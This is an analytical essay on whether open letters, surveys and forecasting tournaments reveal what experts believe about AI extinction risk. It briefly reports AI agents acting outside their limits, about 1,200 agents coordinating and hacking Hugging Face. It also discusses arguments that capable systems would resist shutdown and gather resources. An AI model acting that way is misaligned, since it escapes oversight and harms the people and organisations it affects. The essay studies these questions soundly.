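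A signature can be good evidence that a person believes a claim, because signatories stake their reputations on it and may have to defend it to colleagues, while survey respondents spend only a few minutes on an anonymous form. However, it is often hard to work out exactly what claim a signatory is endorsing.

### Four texts and what people accepted

Four documents supply many of the names that people now cite. They are the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which is the 2023 sentence about extinction; the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*; *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies; and a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

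| Text | Who put their names to it | What they ask for | Is extinction in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | About 350 AI researchers, executives and other public figures at launch | That the world make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority | Yes, as a risk to reduce |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities at launch; later, tens of thousands of people | A conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence | Only in the introduction, as one of several concerns |
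| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,324 employees of AI companies by 2 August | US support for building tools that could slow AI development | No, but it warns of losing control |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | 22 authors | Government monitoring, ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparation for one | Yes, as an extreme possibility |

None of the four includes a probability of extinction.

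The 2023 signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accepted that the risk is real, since nobody can reduce a risk of zero. But the comparison doesn't show how large they thought it was, because people can treat pandemics and nuclear war as priorities without expecting either to kill everyone. The organisers went further in the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about its size that nobody had signed. They also advertised that Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook, were among the signatories, although Norvig's views are much milder than Russell's.

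DailyAI (2023) reported 350 signatories at the launch. The Center sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which helps readers count only the researchers. The press release lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but one of them, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, is under "Other Notable Figures".

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Bengio and Russell supported that letter, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. The 2023 statement put more emphasis on existential risk and asked for no restrictions. So these executives were willing to name extinction in public as long as the text didn't ask them to stop anything,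 and the number of signatures partly reflects how little the signatories had to commit to.

### One demand, three readings

The October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Its signatories disagree about what this means. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell, who signed, as saying that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence.

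Russell added that AI's own developers say it has a significant chance of causing human extinction. His remark is another appeal to expert opinion, so it shouldn't count as a separate estimate of the risk.

The number of signatures is a poor guide to what researchers think. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) put the total at more than 700 on the first day, including Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later gave more than 50,000. The institute's web pages have shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a campaign group's petition, and also 134,015. Most of these people are members of the public, whose opinions matter for public buy-in but are weak evidence about AI.

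Hardin also quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "experts want to ban it". Some do, but most respondents to the AAAI's survey earlier that year rejected a halt to research on artificial general intelligence. The two demands differ, but they are similar enough that Tegmark's unqualified "experts" is misleading.

### The employees' letter

In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated, including technical tools and forms of governance. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but did not mention extinction.

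The letter is unusual in that the share of employees who signed it can be roughly estimated. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of first-day signatories by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or 4% for the three together. Those headcounts include recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed. A low percentage is also weak evidence of dissent, because an employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their job or been on holiday. Non-response was nearly as bad in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, where nine in ten of the researchers invited didn't reply, but those who did reply could express disagreement.

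akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on the day it came out, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 were anonymous, so they hadn't staked their reputations publicly. Seventy signatories had left comments, some giving their reasons for signing. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* put it, the signatories don't agree with each other. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote that the most likely outcomes were good but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. His colleague Michael Tontchev compared facing a superintelligence to a game of chess that humans would "just lose". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

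The list also includes Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned about six weeks later and warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. Nobody could have told from their signatures that Coxon held this view or that Kratzer expected things to go well.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" lets the public think of AI models breaking out of test environments while some signatories privately mean the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer people. He may be right that the ambiguity brought in more signatories, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence about existential risk.

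Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher would sign a vague sentence with probability 0.9 if the risk of extinction is serious and 0.8 if it isn't, and a blunt sentence with probabilities 0.2 and 0.05. A signature on the vague sentence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so it raises a listener's probability that the risk is serious from 5% to 5.6%. A signature on the blunt sentence has a ratio of 4 and raises that probability to 17%. The vague sentence would get at least four times as many signatures, but each would be much weaker evidence.

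Employees have signed blunter texts. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees of AI companies listed the loss of control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction", among the risks they saw. They also asked for whistleblower protection, a riskier request to make of an employer, and that may explain the small number of signatories better than the blunt wording does.

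### A paper with 22 authors

The September 2026 paper differs in that its authors had to agree on an argument. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Better systems would do more research, which would produce still better systems, but improvements would also become harder to find. The balance depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

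They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today's in about a year and a half. They list possible obstacles, such as shortages of computing power and long training runs, and admit that the evidence on these is mixed, indirect or missing. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider such an explosion far from certain.

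The paper mentions extinction when it discusses what might follow if people lost control of AI systems, and lists "at the extreme, the marginalization or extinction of humanity" among the possible catastrophes. It therefore mainly endorses one premise in the argument for AI existential risk, that progress could become extremely fast, and the claim that governments should prepare. A reader who already accepted both would learn little from it about the probability of extinction.

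The authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, those from companies signed in a personal capacity, so the companies have not endorsed it. Several had also signed earlier texts. Hinton and Bengio signed in both 2023 and 2025, Pachocki and Clark signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the computer scientist Dawn Song signed both that letter and the 2023 statement. Adding up the names on all four documents would therefore count some people three times.

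In the same month, state legislators who had written AI safety laws issued a joint statement urging AI companies to coordinate on the pace of development (New York State Assembly, 2026). The statement shows that some lawmakers are worried too, but it is not evidence of what researchers think.

### The researchers who refused

No one publishes a list of the people who declined to sign, so dissenters have to speak up individually. Two of the most eminent did so in May 2023.

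Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, replied to the extinction statement on social media. He wrote that the existential risks to large parts of humanity that came to his mind were pandemics, climate change and asteroids. He argued that AI would be a key part of the solution to these, so people who wanted humanity to survive the next thousand years should make AI go faster. Ng was both denying that AI is an existential risk and arguing about the balance of risks. Even someone who put the risk from AI at 1% could accept the second argument if they thought AI would prevent larger risks.

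A few weeks later Ng talked to Hinton about their disagreement. Both then said that AI scientists needed to reach a consensus on risks, as climate scientists roughly had on climate change, and that a shared view on technical questions would help them do so. Neither claimed that AI scientists already had such a consensus.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. He said that until somebody had a basic design for an AI as intelligent as a dog, it was premature to discuss how to make one safe. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Those tasks are beyond any dog, but they barely test the grasp of the physical world that LeCun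 had in mind.

LeCun also has an argument that doesn't depend on dates. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argued that evolution gave humans that drive and that engineers have no need to build it into machines. Russell answered in an online debate that a machine sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to resist being switched off even without such a drive, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. He and LeCun disagree mainly about whether designers can add reliable limits to a machine's objective. LeCun expects them to do this by ordinary engineering, improving the limits as the systems develop, while Russell thinks a capable machine will find ways around limits that people failed to specify properly.

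LeCun's case also shows how little a signature can reveal about the signer's view of the risk. In 2017 he endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a list of guidelines for AI research. One of them calls for efforts to mitigate existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. A sceptic can accept that, since a tiny expected impact would call for a tiny effort.

In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an opposing open letter that described AI as a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, nearly four times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its launch. These counts don't show which view is more common among experts, because we don't know how many people had the chance to sign either one, and BCS drew on a much broader profession. Willison (2026) describes an industry letter from July 2026 defending open-weight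 models, which anyone can download and run. Its signatories oppose some of the policies that worried researchers favour, but people can defend open models without holding any particular view on extinction.

### Panels that have to report disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Bengio chairs the report. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advises the writers, who have the final say over the text. Their job is to summarise the research, including where experts disagree, so someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can still contribute.

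On loss of control, the report concludes that current systems show early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at the level such a scenario would require. It adds that experts differ widely on how likely the scenario is. Some find it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. Bengio, who chaired the report, is one of the most worried researchers in the field and has signed much stronger texts, so the cautious wording probably comes from the process and not from his own opinion. This makes the report better evidence than any of the open letters of what experts jointly accept, which is that the question is open.

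The United Nations General Assembly also created a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly asked them to summarize existing research each year in a way that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend policies, and it excluded military uses of AI. Under that mandate, the panel could report how far experts agree on existential risk, but it would depend on the same research as everyone else.

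### The comparison with climate change

People who want an authoritative verdict on AI risk often look to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988, as a model. The panel took three decades to reach the verdict it is now known for. In 1990 its scientists were certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but wrote that observations were unlikely to show this unequivocally for a decade or more. In 1995 they found that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. By 2007 they considered it "very likely" that people had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 they called human influence "unequivocal".

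Three kinds of evidence moved them. The first was measurements, including a continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958. The second was models that had passed tests. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 14 matched later observations after correcting for differences between the assumed and actual causes of warming. The third was a large literature. The 2021 report on the physical science alone cites more than 14,000 publications.

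AI researchers can measure what systems are able to do and record how they misbehave. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. This is direct evidence that AI systems can act outside their intended limits, but even a long series of similar incidents wouldn't measure how likely such behaviour is to end in extinction.

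AI risk research has no counterpart to the tested climate models. The calculation with r comes closest. It makes a prediction that people could check, but it extrapolates from past data to a situation that has never occurred, in which machines do all the research. It also covers only the speed of progress. No model of the later steps, from very capable systems to human extinction, has passed a test. The literature is growing quickly, but much of the work relevant to those steps consists of arguments and of experiments on systems far weaker than the ones people fear.

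IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding separately from the agreement among experts, so that agreement isn't mistaken for evidence. On that scale, the claim that AI is likely to cause extinction would have limited evidence and low agreement. The claim that superintelligence would be safe would rate no higher, and the October 2025 signatories want a "broad scientific consensus" on that claim before anyone builds superintelligence. Scientists haven't agreed on either the danger or the safety, so sceptics and signatories can both correctly point to a lack of consensus. Which side should have to wait for one depends on how much risk to accept, and AI researchers have no special authority on that question.

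## Are AI researchers experts on this question?

AI researchers know more than other people about how AI systems work, so it is natural to assume that they also know more about whether such systems could end humanity. But that question has at least four parts, which call for different kinds of knowledge:

1. What will AI systems be able to do, and when?
2. Will very capable systems pursue objectives that nobody intended?
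3. If they do, could people notice and correct them in time?
4. How would companies, governments and armies respond?

An AI researcher's training mostly covers the first part, though most researchers work on improving a method over the next few months rather than forecasting what all methods will have achieved by 2070. Training also covers some of the second part, since people who train systems with rewards often see them exploit a badly written objective. The third part combines engineering, computer security and management, because an off switch is useless if a company won't press it while the system is making money. The fourth part is closest to the work of political scientists, economists and historians, though perhaps no field has expertise in it.

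Knowing the probability of the first part exactly can still leave the overall risk very uncertain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a catastrophe requires all four parts to go badly, and that a researcher multiplies four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier parts have already gone badly. She knows that the first, which concerns her own subject, is exactly 0.8, but she knows only that each of the others lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The product could then be anything from 0.08% (0.8 × 0.1³) to 10% (0.8 × 0.5³), a 125-fold range.

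Other people may do no better. A historian who knows a lot about how governments respond to new weapons still lacks expertise in the other three parts of the question.

### When to trust an expert's judgment

Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist who spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions are often excellent. They expected to disagree about when professionals deserve trust, and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give two conditions for skilled intuition:

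- The environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen.
- The expert has had long practice at reading those signs, with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, because the signs exist and the nurses have seen many sick babies. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since the price of a stock already reflects any public sign of how it will do. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class as stock picking.

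They also warn that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks and unskilled at similar-looking ones. Auditors can be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Neither the professional nor the audience can easily see where the skill ends. The professional's confidence is a poor guide, because thin evidence feels convincing when it is consistent.

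AI researchers find out fairly soon whether they were right that a larger model would do better on a test, but they may never find out whether their predictions about AI in 2070 were right. They get plenty of feedback about unintended objectives from existing systems, which helps if much more capable systems fail in similar ways. But nobody has had practice at correcting a system that is better than its overseers at nearly everything.

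People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. AI engineers who have always managed to correct weak systems could wrongly conclude that they will be able to correct stronger ones. Researchers who regularly provoke misbehaviour in artificial tests could instead become too pessimistic.

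These conditions apply to intuitive judgments, not to arguments that other people can check step by step, such as the off-switch result in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Astronomers can predict the next century's eclipses without having practised on them, because their theory has passed so many other tests. But no such theory produces a figure like 5% for human extinction, so a researcher who gives that figure is making a judgment that nobody has been able to practise.

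The best-known evidence on long-range judgments of this kind comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found in a study published in 2005 that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein took this to mean that the task is impossible. They ask readers how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female.

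"Impossible" now looks too strong. In 2023 Tetlock and other researchers reported that on some kinds of question, experts beat simple extrapolation from past rates even 25 years ahead, though their forecasts were much less accurate than those for up to two years ahead. But the study covered slow-moving features of world politics, where the past is a reasonable guide, so it is weaker evidence that experts can forecast the effects of a machine that has never existed.

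### AI specialists against superforecasters

Tetlock's research also drew attention to superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. If specialist knowledge is not enough, they might do better. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

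Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers offered money for persuasive explanations. They could not reward people for being right about 2100, so on long-range questions they rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. These were the median answers on AI:

| By 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
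|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups also disagreed about other dangers, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that they were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

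After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if the participants had been examining the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is safer when nobody will find out for decades whether they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

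This counts against the most worried participants, but only slightly, because misjudging other people's opinions is a different mistake from misjudging AI. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also tended to give lower estimates of every risk, but that result needs the same caution. Superforecasters beat the experts at this mainly because they better predicted other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. Their skill at guessing each other's opinions doesn't show that those opinions are right.

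Many of the teams' written arguments had little to do with machine learning. Participants who gave low figures stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since an AI would have to hunt down thousands of people in remote jungles and on small islands who posed no threat to it, for no obvious benefit. Others answered that an AI might design a pathogen or start a nuclear war. A researcher who trains language models has no particular expertise in any of this. Superforecasters, who have shown skill on geopolitical questions, might reasonably claim more.

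AI specialists also have a claim to expertise on this question. Most people have a rough idea of how wars and governments work from years of news, but in 2022 few outside the field understood AI even that well. Superforecasters also tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and there are no events similar to an AI existential catastrophe.

### What months of argument changed

Perhaps the two sides had not understood each other. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time. Peter McCluskey, a participant who was worried about AI, had half forgotten that intelligent people could think recent progress was mostly hype, and wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed.

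*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt, in April and May 2023, with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists on AI risk. In regular video calls, members of opposite camps had to summarise each other's views.

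The participants were good at the summaries, but this barely changed their forecasts. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three had learned this from the news, not from the sceptics.

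Those figures are for existential catastrophe, defined more narrowly than Bostrom defines it. The organisers counted extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A prosperous world under permanent machine control would not have counted. The two groups also disagreed about a broader range of disasters, including ones with many survivors. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

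The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events before 2030 that might change people's minds. One of the best suggestions was that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration like this would shift their views. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't settle the question, because breaking into a company doesn't show that they could survive an attempt to switch them off.

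The two groups agreed much more about the first of the four parts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 there would be AI better than people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

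Some of the disagreement came from broader differences in outlook. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a long chain of theoretical steps. People do not learn which of these starting points is right by studying computer science, and both groups had thought about the question for weeks.

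### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI have now reached their dates. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, it asked when machines would manage various tasks as well as people. The results were mixed:

- **Early.** The median respondent expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022.
- **About on time.** Respondents expected a program capable of winning the World Series of Poker by about 2020. The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019.
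- **Late.** They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as quickly as shop staff by about 2022, and in 2022 no robot could.

Respondents underestimated progress with language and overestimated progress with physical objects. Researchers corrected themselves in the later surveys, giving earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence.

The tournament is a cleaner test because specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares their forecasts with what happened. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension with long passages). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad,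 where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Probability that AI specialists gave it | Probability that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters' predictions were less accurate every time. The median specialist expected the gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035.

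These four results favour the specialists' view of AI progress. Each is two to four times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would be right only if the results were independent. They aren't, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models largely explains all four, so together they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

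Across the 38 questions whose answers are known, experts forecasting within their own fields were almost exactly as accurate overall as superforecasters. The typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, and in AI they happened to be right.

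The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts to forecast AI progress. In a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. For decades, people who doubted AI researchers could point to how often they had promised too much, but on benchmarks, at least, the usual mistake is now to predict too little.

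### Does an error about speed matter for catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament participants who had forecast the short-range questions best were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks than the others. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated, because just 38 questions had been answered and many of them had nothing to do with AI. Still, it means that nobody can cite a short-range forecasting record as a reason to trust one side over the other on extinction.

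Someone who thinks extinction this century is unlikely because powerful AI is a very long way off should still become more worried on learning that it is close. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%.

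By this reckoning, a superforecaster who had been badly wrong about the speed of AI should have raised their estimate of the risk more than fourfold, to half the specialists' original estimate. The specialists' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the supposition and six times afterwards. Most of the gap must therefore come from disagreement about something other than when powerful AI will arrive, presumably whether such systems would turn on people and whether people could stop them.

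There is almost no track record on those other parts, and it will grow slowly. Both groups expect humanity to be alive in 2030, so surviving until then would do little to show which group is right.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on figures like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count how often similar events have happened, but nothing like an AI takeover has happened before. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory describes how AI might cause extinction. This leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why a government should burden people who don't share a forecaster's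 hunch.

They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions tells us little about skill with very small probabilities. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's figures imply a 37% chance of that outcome, and the second's imply a 90% chance. The hundred results therefore favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, and we have no results at all for human extinction.

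A survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament gives more support to their case. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when the question used percentages, and one in 15 million when it used odds and different examples. An Institute employee said the size of this effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He is probably right, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate several hundredfold.

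The usual reply is that decisions need some estimate. A government that declines to regulate because the probability is unknown is acting as though it were low, and regulating would assume a higher one. Leaving the number out of official documents only makes the assumption harder to criticise.

The strength of this reply depends on the policy. If a safety rule is justified whenever the risk of extinction is above 0.1%, both the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% support it, so a government does not need to know which group is right. But if a much more expensive rule is justified only when the risk is above 1%, the specialists' figure supports it and the superforecasters' does not. A government that picks one of those figures is relying on the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

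They would accept policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Several people on the other side want something similar. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high". When the tournament's organisers asked specialists and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, the two groups divided it in much the same way and both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the AI risk differed by a factor of eight.

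### A question without a field

Holden Karnofsky objected to relying on AI researchers on the grounds that no established field of expertise covers this kind of question. A climate scientist's opinion carries weight because climate scientists share methods, train in them for years and would object if a colleague misapplied them. People who study AI existential risk have not agreed on a method that turns evidence into a probability.

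If Karnofsky is right, deferring to Yann LeCun's reassurance is no more reasonable than deferring to Geoffrey Hinton's alarm. Sceptics sometimes point out that worried researchers are speaking outside their field, then quote unworried researchers who are also speaking outside theirs.

Some social scientists think it is a mistake to ask AI researchers for these forecasts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise AI Impacts for treating its respondents as people with privileged access to the future. They think asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided scientists usually are. In their own survey of more than 4,000 researchers, they wanted to ask about the researchers' field instead, and only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

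They connect this to a finding by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the people who built and used nuclear missile guidance systems. The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy knew how many assumptions had gone into it, and they were fairly uncertain. People one step removed, who relied on the missiles and trusted the institutions behind them, were the most confident. Those who were further away, or hostile to the whole programme, were uncertain again. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty among the middle group the "certainty trough".

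In AI, the people one step removed might include executives, investors, campaigners and journalists. If the pattern holds, the most confident claims that AI will or won't cause extinction will tend to come from people who depend on researchers' results without seeing how they were produced. O'Donovan and colleagues say that their survey supports this. Its respondents were divided on whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, with 51% agreeing, 24% disagreeing and 25% doing neither. But O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask people one step removed the same question, so they cannot show that such people are more certain. Asking researchers for their greatest worry also does not measure how certain they are.

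It is also unclear who counts as close. An engineer who trains large models is close to today's systems, but nobody has worked with a superintelligence, because none exists. MacKenzie's insiders were uncertain about missiles they had designed and tested. An AI researcher who feels equally uncertain about extinction has equally good reason to distrust a forecast of 90% and a forecast of one in a million.

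## Do shared sources, selection and interests explain the opinions?

If a few writers persuaded everyone who worries about AI existential risk, a list of a thousand worried researchers contains only a few independent opinions. The history of the idea gives some support to the suspicion that this happened. Burden and colleagues recall that when Alan Turing speculated about thinking machines in 1950, he admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. Two of his contemporaries then supplied the main parts of the modern worry. Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose, and I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion.

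The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who drew heavily on Good in 1993, thought that an intelligence explosion could bring the "physical extinction of the human race". The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that runaway progress would arrive in 2045 and looked forward to it.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI. He wanted to build superintelligent AI and thought people could make it friendly. The institute turned to the dangers only later. Steve Omohundro then argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, because these help it succeed. Nick Bostrom developed this into what he called instrumental convergence. He added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine won't necessarily be kinder. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*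 brought these arguments to a large audience.

AI researchers began to organise almost at once. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists a conference on safe AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley in August 2016 and a conference at Asilomar in January 2017, whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed. Burden and colleagues think that both the book and the new AI systems drew people to the problem. The timing fits the view that researchers became worried because of the book, but neural networks had also started to improve quickly in 2012, too close to the book's publication for the dates to separate the two effects.

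### Who reasoned independently?

The researchers who became more concerned in spring 2023 were probably reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were new, since Bostrom's book was nearly ten years old by then. Their opinions still aren't independent, because they all reacted to the same systems.

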